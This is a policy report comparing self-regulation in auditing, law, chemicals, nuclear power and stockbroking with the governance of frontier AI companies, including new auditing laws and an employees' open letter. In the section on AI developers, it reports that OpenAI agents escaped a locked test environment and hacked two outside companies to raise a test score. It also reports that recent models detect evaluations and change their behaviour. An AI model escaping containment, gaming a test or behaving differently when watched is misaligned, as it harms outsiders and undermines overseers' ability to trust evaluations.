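The dental and medical boards kept most of their powers after losing disputes, but American auditors lost theirs in 2002. Until then, their professional institute, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the standards for auditing public companies, and the large firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. No large firm had ever failed one of these peer reviews. The profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw this system. When the board agreed in 2000 to examine whether firms were staying independent of their clients as required, the profession's committee refused to pay for the work.

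Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and overstated its profits, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so a strict audit would have put a good deal of Andersen's income at risk. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a recent peer review by Deloitte, another accounting firm. The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the profession's peer review program, voted to disband in January 2002.

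Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, after a second Andersen client, WorldCom, admitted to a large accounting fraud. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and gave accountants much less control over it. Only two of its five members may be accountants. Public companies must fund it through a fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The main worries about the standards body that AI companies are planning, which a later section examines, are also about who pays for it and who holds its seats.

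Reasonable evidence suggests that audits improved. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the act, and that their work had been worse than that of auditors who stayed. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The comparison is useful because both groups audited companies listed in the United States, although the countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways. The board's inspection results are less informative because its inspectors change their methods and choice of audits from year to year.

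Outside regulation did not end the audit industry's influence over its regulator. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board needs people who understand auditing, and the big firms employ most of them. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with the help of people who had moved from the board to the firm. Some KPMG partners used the lists to improve the files before inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

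### English legal services after Clementi

In England and Wales, the government intervened mainly because lawyers handled complaints badly and restricted competition. The Law Society both represented solicitors and regulated them, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. Clients had to take complaints about solicitors to an office run by the Law Society, where thousands of cases had piled up by the late 1990s. A government-appointed commissioner later fined the Law Society for inadequate plans to deal with complaints.

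In 2003 the government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the regulation of lawyers. He considered moving all of it to a new public authority, but his December 2004 report recommended leaving day-to-day regulation with bodies close to the profession, provided that they separated it from representing lawyers' interests. A new board with a majority of non-lawyers would oversee these bodies. An independent office would handle complaints, and non-lawyers would be able to own law firms.

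The Legal Services Act 2007 put most of this into law. The Law Society and the Bar Council had already set up the SRA and the Bar Standards Board as separate regulatory arms. The Legal Services Board, which oversees both, took up its full powers in January 2010. The Legal Ombudsman began taking clients' complaints that October, almost six years after Clementi's report. Lawyers still pay for the whole system through their practising fees and levies, so the act mainly changed who makes decisions.

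The results are mixed. Outsiders entered the market, and a 2015 survey found that firms with the new forms of ownership were more likely than other law firms to introduce new services, though innovative firms may have been keener to adopt the new structure. But in 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority, the government's competition regulator, found that competition was not working well for individuals and small businesses, partly because few firms published their prices. Two years later the SRA made firms publish prices for some common services, so an outside authority again had to press for a change that made members less comfortable.

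An independent body, the Legal Ombudsman, took over complaints handling, but by 2021 it had a large backlog of its own, and some clients waited more than a year for an investigation. The SRA's worst recent failure involved Axiom Ince, a law firm that collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. An independent review for the Legal Services Board concluded that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. This failure need not indicate capture, since a regulator can miss a fraud without trying to protect anyone.

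### Were the outside regulators faster?

The American audit board needed standards as soon as it opened, so on 16 April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's existing ones as "interim" rules, many of which stayed in force for two decades.

| Subject | Previous text | Replacement or amendment adopted | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk and gathering evidence | Interim standards, April 2003 | August 2010 | 7 years 4 months |
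| Confirming balances with banks and customers | Interim standard, April 2003 | September 2023 | 20 years 5 months |
| Auditors' general responsibilities | Interim standards, April 2003 | May 2024 | 21 years 1 month |
| Firms' quality control | Interim standards, April 2003 | May 2024 | 21 years 1 month |
| Technology-assisted analysis | Board's own standards, August 2010 | June 2024 | 13 years 10 months |

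As with the professions' codes, these intervals are upper limits on the revision lag, but the interim standard on confirmations was clearly out of date. Auditors send confirmation requests to check that a client's bank balances and debts are real. The AICPA wrote the standard in the early 1990s, before most companies used email, and the audit board replaced it only 14 years after its first consultation on the subject. In 2025 the board also postponed the new quality control standard by a year, to December 2026.

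Technology-assisted analysis means using software to examine a company's electronic records, often every transaction rather than a sample. The 2024 amendments specify how auditors should follow up unusual items the software flags and check that electronic records from outside the company are reliable. The board's staff had begun researching the subject by 2017, so if the 2010 standards were out of date by then, the revision lag was about seven years. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the first audit under them is the one for 2026.

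The AICPA is an unusually good comparison because it kept setting standards for audits of private companies after the audit board replaced it for public ones. In April 2003 both bodies had the same text. The AICPA had redrafted nearly all of its standards by the end of 2012, though much of that work was to make them clearer and closer to international ones. In July 2020 it issued a new standard on audit evidence that covers automated tools, almost four years before the audit board's amendments.

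The audit board was not always slow. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required auditors to report on companies' internal financial controls, and the board adopted a standard for that work in March 2004, 11 months after it took over the interim rules. No statute set a date for replacing the rest of those rules. The board also put much of its early effort into inspections, which the profession had done badly, while the inherited standards were at least usable. Political changes also interrupted the work. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2018 and most of it again by early 2022.

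English lawyers had a similar experience with generative AI. The Bar Council published its note more than two years before the Bar Standards Board issued guidance or the SRA issued its warning notice. A representative body can publish quickly, partly because nobody can lose a licence for ignoring its advice. A regulator has to expect lawyers to challenge its wording in a disciplinary case. The 2007 Act also gave neither regulator a deadline for responding to a new technology.

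## Which industry codes have changed how companies behave?

Industry codes are harder to enforce than binding rules for professionals, because a company that leaves its trade association can usually carry on trading, while a lawyer who loses a licence has to stop practising. Three American schemes dealt with this problem in different ways. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, relied on persuasion. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends inspectors into power stations and has the backing of a government regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbroking firms and which some people want to copy for AI, can fine its members and expel them.

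### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Canadian producers launched an industry code called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989, almost five years after Bhopal, and required every member to take part.

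The American scheme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and the safety of chemical processes. The codes did not set specific results for companies to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in theory have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the assessments, and the association expelled no companies.

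King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two ways an industry code can fail. If the industry association cannot keep bad performers out, they have a strong reason to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Economists call this *adverse selection*. If nobody checks what members do, a company can benefit from the reputation of membership while making less effort than it would have made alone, which is *moral hazard*. Other scholars expected members to improve anyway, because companies would learn from one another and their chief executives would not want to look bad in front of their peers.

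To test these predictions, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

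Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the scheme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left. Neither test showed members improving faster. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind competitors outside the scheme.

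The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than King and Lenox's conclusion suggests. The firms that took part in 1990 were largely the association's existing members, so they had not joined the association to hide poor performance behind a code. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

Moral hazard has better support. Comparing members with nonmembers can mislead, because the companies that join may be those that find pollution hardest to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow can then join Responsible Care more cheaply, because it has to do that work anyway, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana,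 where nothing else has changed. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, membership is the likely cause.

A published study of Responsible Care covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by participating companies released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-participants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The method could overstate the harm if a company such as Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. An earlier draft of the study, which used a slightly smaller sample, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. It is safer to conclude that the scheme failed to reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a particular amount.

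The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, count an accident if it killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Oddly, accidents linked to process safety or to breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, more than the fall in all accidents. That is a reason to prefer the smaller estimate, which would still mean savings of $180 million a year.

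Both findings could be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its staff, so managers have good reason to follow useful safety advice even if nobody checks. But most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A code without penalties may therefore work where companies learn something from it that serves their own interest.

### Adding outside checks

The association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, tightened Responsible Care slowly. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that it set no deadline for members to adopt all the practices until 1996, when it chose the end of 1999, ten years after the launch. It also began giving the names of lagging firms to its board's Responsible Care committee. Some of those firms reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure.

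The programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, said in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) that it was taking Lenox's research seriously and that a new management system had replaced the old codes. By then, government rules covered 75 percent of the activities in the original scheme, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The code had therefore lost much of its original purpose of going beyond the law. Compulsory certification by outside auditors began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

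*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. This is probably because auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals but did not limit its emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

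Responsible Care changed how chemical companies treated the firms they did business with. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members, all of which had begun to audit the safety of their carriers. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short. The distributors responded with their own code in 1991. Their association later required outside checks and ended the memberships of firms that refused them, three in 1995 and nine more after 1998. Members accepted the checks because their suppliers were already demanding audits, and one common audit was less trouble than many different ones. When Nash wrote, nobody had tested whether the distributors' stricter code made them cleaner or safer.

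### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry acted much sooner after its own disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the companies that ran American nuclear plants created INPO. They had realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The best-known study of the institute, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea. Rees judged the institute's self-regulation a surprising success.

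*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO inspected nuclear plants at the time. A team of about 20 visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks on site and also watched staff handle simulated problems. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

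The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rated each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every site's rating. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own together, also charged less to insure sites with good ratings. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 no company had tried to leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes that plant operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island and that it did not prevent the accident. Trout suggests that an insurer owned by its customers is better at making them act together than one owned by outside shareholders.

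INPO keeps its ratings from the public but tells the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. By 2000 it had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, according to King and Lenox, and one of these cases led to a shutdown.

The best-documented confrontation was between the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, and Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. In 1985 an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) saw an operator dozing at the controls. The NRC ordered the plant shut down in March 1987, 27 months after INPO's warning.

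Philadelphia Electric then proposed a reorganisation. INPO's president, Zack Pate, objected that it left mostly the same managers in charge, and an industry panel convened by INPO also condemned the company's recovery plan. The company's president resigned in February 1988, as TMIA records, and several other executives lost their jobs. The oil spill report treats this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had power. But INPO's pressure had failed for more than two years, and the managers left only after the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", had closed the plant and the company was losing money.

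Nuclear plants became safer over INPO's first three decades. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they did for Responsible Care.

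Peer inspection also has limits. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant regularly and missed the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both bodies of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

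### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a stockbroking firm cannot avoid its oversight by resigning. Until 1983 a firm could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead, but Congress removed that option. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members. It has more than 3,000 member firms, which employ over 600,000 registered brokers.

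Members fund FINRA, but people from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board. FINRA writes rules, sets exams for new brokers, monitors trading, and examines each firm at least once every few years and riskier firms more often. It can fine or suspend firms and individuals, bar people from the industry and expel firms. The SEC approves its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

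FINRA routinely uses these powers. It imposed fines of about $55 million in 2022, just under $90 million in 2023 and about $60 million in 2024. In most years it also expels a handful of firms and bars a couple of hundred people. In 2021 it imposed its largest penalty, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers, partly for giving them misleading information. The fine was about 3 percent of Robinhood's revenue that year.

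Penalties on this scale have not stopped repeat offences. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public data to study the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but other firms hired many of them, and those firms tended to have worse misconduct records. Nobody can say how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, because membership is compulsory and there is no comparable group outside it.

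The most serious failures involved powerful members or large frauds. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which cost investors money. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association had to separate its regulatory work from running the market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. This fits the pattern of weak capture described earlier, and outsiders discovered the problem and forced the association to fix it.

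FINRA and its predecessor also failed to catch Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who ran two of the largest investment frauds in American history. They regularly examined Madoff's brokerage, which was a member, but the fraud took place in an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. In Stanford's case, a committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue the warnings effectively, partly because they doubted that the certificates Stanford sold were securities under FINRA's rules. The SEC, which was supposed to catch what FINRA missed, also missed both frauds for years.

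In November 2024 a federal appeals court limited FINRA's strongest sanction, expulsion. It found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power alone.

FINRA's powers did not make it unusually quick to respond to AI. It published a notice on generative AI in June 2024, almost 19 months after ChatGPT's launch and a month before the ABA's Opinion 512. Like the ABA, it mainly told members that existing rules applied.

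### What went with better results?

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm stay outside? | Yes | Yes | Not easily, because of insurance | No, by law |
| Who checks members? | They check themselves | Outside auditors | INPO staff and people from other plants | FINRA staff |
| What do they check? | Adoption of listed practices | Management systems | How the plant runs | Trades, records and treatment of customers |
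| What happens to laggards? | Private pressure, no expulsions | They risk failing certification | Low ratings, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Fines, bans or expulsion |
| Results | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents | No measurable change | Large safety gains, cause uncertain | Regular penalties, but major frauds missed |

INPO has the best record. Its inspectors examined what companies did and could bring consequences for those that ignored them. FINRA can do both too, but its record is mixed. The 2005 change to Responsible Care is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because the association added outside auditors while the industry stayed much the same. The auditors, who checked management systems instead of emissions, made little difference. King and Lenox had proposed that a scheme needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties, and certification supplied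 only part of that.

Government involvement is not enough either. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a voluntary SEC programme, started in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged how far house prices could fall.

Three schemes cannot show which of these conditions mattered, because the industries also differed in other ways. INPO dealt with 26 companies that used similar technology and, in its early years, hardly competed with one another. They might have cooperated well even without the insurer or the NRC. Responsible Care had about 160 members among roughly 1,500 competing firms, and FINRA has thousands of members. The measures of success also differ, and rare accidents, emissions and hidden fraud are not equally easy to count.

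Electric utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations. They managed the ash under a voluntary industry plan while the government held off on regulating it. In December 2008, an ash dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. The Authority also ran nuclear plants, where it had to satisfy both the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The contrast suggests that a company's conduct can depend on the scheme it works under, although the danger of a reactor accident was also a strong reason to take more care.

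## How do AI developers differ from a self-regulating profession?

The self-regulation records of lawyers, doctors and chemical companies can help predict what AI companies will do only if the groups are alike in relevant ways. AI developers work for companies that sell products, and they don't need a licence.

### What medicine has and AI development lacked

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, which had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that these principles would probably not work as well in AI development as they had in medicine, because the field lacked common aims and duties to the people it served, a professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

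Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a *fiduciary duty*, a duty to put patients' interests before their own. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies' main fiduciary duties are to shareholders. Mittelstadt accepted that hospitals also have to cover their costs, but thought that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to do so.

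This has changed only slightly since 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. US Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty normally requires reasonable precautions, which is less than a doctor owes a patient. Requiring developers to be as loyal to their users as doctors are to patients might not help much either, because they could still harm everybody else.

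Medicine could also learn from a long history of failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt saw no comparable turning point in AI, whose developers come from many fields with different norms. The codes of the ACM and the IEEE, an engineering association, were shorter and more theoretical than medicine's.

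AI may have had its turning point in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Within nine days of the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. Medicine was much slower. After the press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, Congress took two years to pass a law on research ethics, and the Belmont Report took six. But the rules that came out of Tuskegee applied to researchers across the country, whereas OpenAI paused only its own training.

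Doctors rarely apply abstract principles directly. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases turn the principles into specific requirements, which the profession has tested and revised over decades. AI developers had no proven equivalent in 2019. They now have *safety frameworks*, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. These are far more specific than a promise to respect "human dignity", but they depend on reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. INPO's inspectors never had to worry that a reactor would behave differently under inspection, but Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that recent models can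 detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

Accountability has changed the most since Mittelstadt wrote. At that time, a bad doctor could lose the right to practise, but a programmer expelled by the ACM could keep programming. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. California and Illinois also protect employees who report violations, which partly addresses Mittelstadt's worry that developers who put the public first would face serious personal consequences.

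Legislatures, not the developers' peers, supplied this accountability, and the fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, while FINRA's fine for Robinhood was about 3 percent of Robinhood's annual revenue. Rost still describes voluntary commitments as the governance that operates in practice for the most capable AI. He also rates them the weakest in design of the six arrangements he compared, although these ratings are one person's judgement.

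### Making the capability

A bar association can tell lawyers how to use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides what ChatGPT can do and when the next version comes out. An AI company also sees a new capability before anybody else, so it could have a rule ready on the day of release. Its response lag would be zero if measured from general availability, as it is for the professions.

That measure is too generous to AI companies, because their models can do damage before release. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. For a developer, time should be counted from when a model first runs inside the company. A rule that takes effect before the product's release can still come too late.

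The hack also harmed companies that had not asked the agents to do anything for them. Professional discipline relies heavily on complaints from clients, opponents and judges, but Hugging Face had no professional body to complain to. Sharma (2023), who argues for licensing AI engineers in *Setting a Higher Bar*, points out that older professions harm outsiders too. A city orders a bridge, but its citizens suffer if the bridge collapses. Enron hired its own accountants, but their mistakes harmed the public. Sharma is right that the difference is one of degree. The risk to outsiders makes auditing a closer parallel to AI than medicine is, which is discouraging because Congress largely ended self-regulation in auditing.

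Building AI doesn't require a licence that could be revoked, so an engineer dismissed for recklessness can join another company or start one. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would create a rough equivalent of licence suspension for companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The company could still work on its other models, whereas a suspended lawyer cannot take any cases.

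### Why AI companies could be faster

A rule for frontier AI needs to reach very few organisations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. By comparison, INPO dealt with 26 companies, and American bar rules cover about 1.3 million lawyers.

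These companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so they don't have to learn about it from law journals, as the ABA's committee did with email. A company can rewrite its policy in days and apply it to all staff at once, while the ABA had to wait years for states to adopt Comment 8.

AI companies can also change the tool itself. If a company trains a model to refuse a dangerous request, the change applies to every user of that model, and none of them needs to take a course. A bar association could not stop invented citations this way, which may explain why Charlotin credits the recent decline in cases more to better models than to better lawyers.

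The same speed lets a company weaken a rule in days, and competition may give it a reason to. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that competition rewards whoever is willing to "move fastest and accept the most risk". A bar association's slow procedures at least make it hard for members to drop an inconvenient rule before anyone notices.

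### Attempts to license the work

The debate over licensing software engineers is decades old (Schneier, *Licensing AI Engineers*, 2024). The ACM opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought the field too immature. Engineering bodies went ahead anyway. Ten state licensing boards supported a national exam, and the council that runs American engineering exams expected to need two and a half to three years to prepare it (C+S Engineer, *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*). Two branches of the IEEE and the Texas licensing board helped develop the exam (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018).

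Candidates first sat the exam in 2013. The first five sittings drew 81 people, and only 19 registered for the one in April 2018. The council, NCEES, stopped offering the exam after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blamed a preliminary test in general engineering that many competent software engineers had not studied for.

A bigger obstacle was that hardly anyone needed the licence. Most American states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without one, and software companies did not ask for it. Because the licence was voluntary and attracted few people, the exam does not show what effect a compulsory one would have had.

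Sharma wants a compulsory licence for AI engineers, created by statute. A body of AI engineers would decide who qualifies, write codes of practice and punish breaches. Courts would judge engineers by their profession's standards, as they judge doctors. A licence would also protect engineers against their employers. If managers demanded an early release, a licensed engineer could refuse to skip a safety check, and a company that overruled the engineer would risk liability.

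This argument works best when one person's signature matters, as it does for a bridge design. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing, starting with developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. But he noted that large teams build AI, that problems rarely trace back to one person, and that employers constrain what developers can do. He wanted reformers to examine companies and their business models as well as individuals. If a principled engineer left a frontier company, the company could find another licensed engineer to sign.

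Legislators have been more interested in licensing the people who check AI companies. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that California, Illinois and Virginia enacted in 2026. BillTrack50 (2025), a bill-tracking site, summarises a New York proposal that would instead bring members of the older professions into AI development.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
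|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Bars anyone outside a state registry from auditing AI | Enacted 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene groups to set standards for auditors | Enacted 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit | Enacted 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study how to license auditors | Enacted 2026 |
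| Federal FRONTIER Act | Licenses auditors and makes the largest developers hire one | Bill, July 2026 |
| New York bill | Requires a licensed or certified professional to help build AI for fields such as law and medicine | In committee, January 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire a licensed auditor if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

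Supporters of such auditors expect them to keep up with AI better than officials could. When the June draft came out, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The history of financial auditing supports this only in part, since the AICPA modernised its standards sooner than the public audit board did but also ran the peer reviews that no large firm failed. Developers would hire their own auditors under the FRONTIER Act, as Enron did, and the bill's drafters seem aware of the danger, since they would have a federal watchdog report every year on the auditors' independence. (An industry body might certify auditors instead, an idea that a later section considers.)

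### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI developers have no professional association with authority over them, but they have begun to speak collectively. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if one becomes necessary.

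The letter's website listed 1,171 signatures at one point, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees of competing companies seldom speak publicly together about the dangers of their own work, and this letter came close to what a profession's members do when they warn the public. In another joint letter in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

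Most employees did not sign the letter. In an early count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and appear to cover all employees, including recruiters and lawyers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, lists 267 of the first 1,134 signatories as anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

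That endorsement gave the letter weight but makes it harder to call independent. A medical association can criticise hospitals, but people who run the AI companies signed this letter. It was also carefully worded. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi thinks a blunter text would have lost signatures, which seems likely.

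The people who signed the letter still cannot write rules that bind their colleagues, investigate a company, or decide who may train a model. A bar association or medical board would have at least some of these powers. The letter also does not protect signatories from being fired if they refuse to work on something dangerous.

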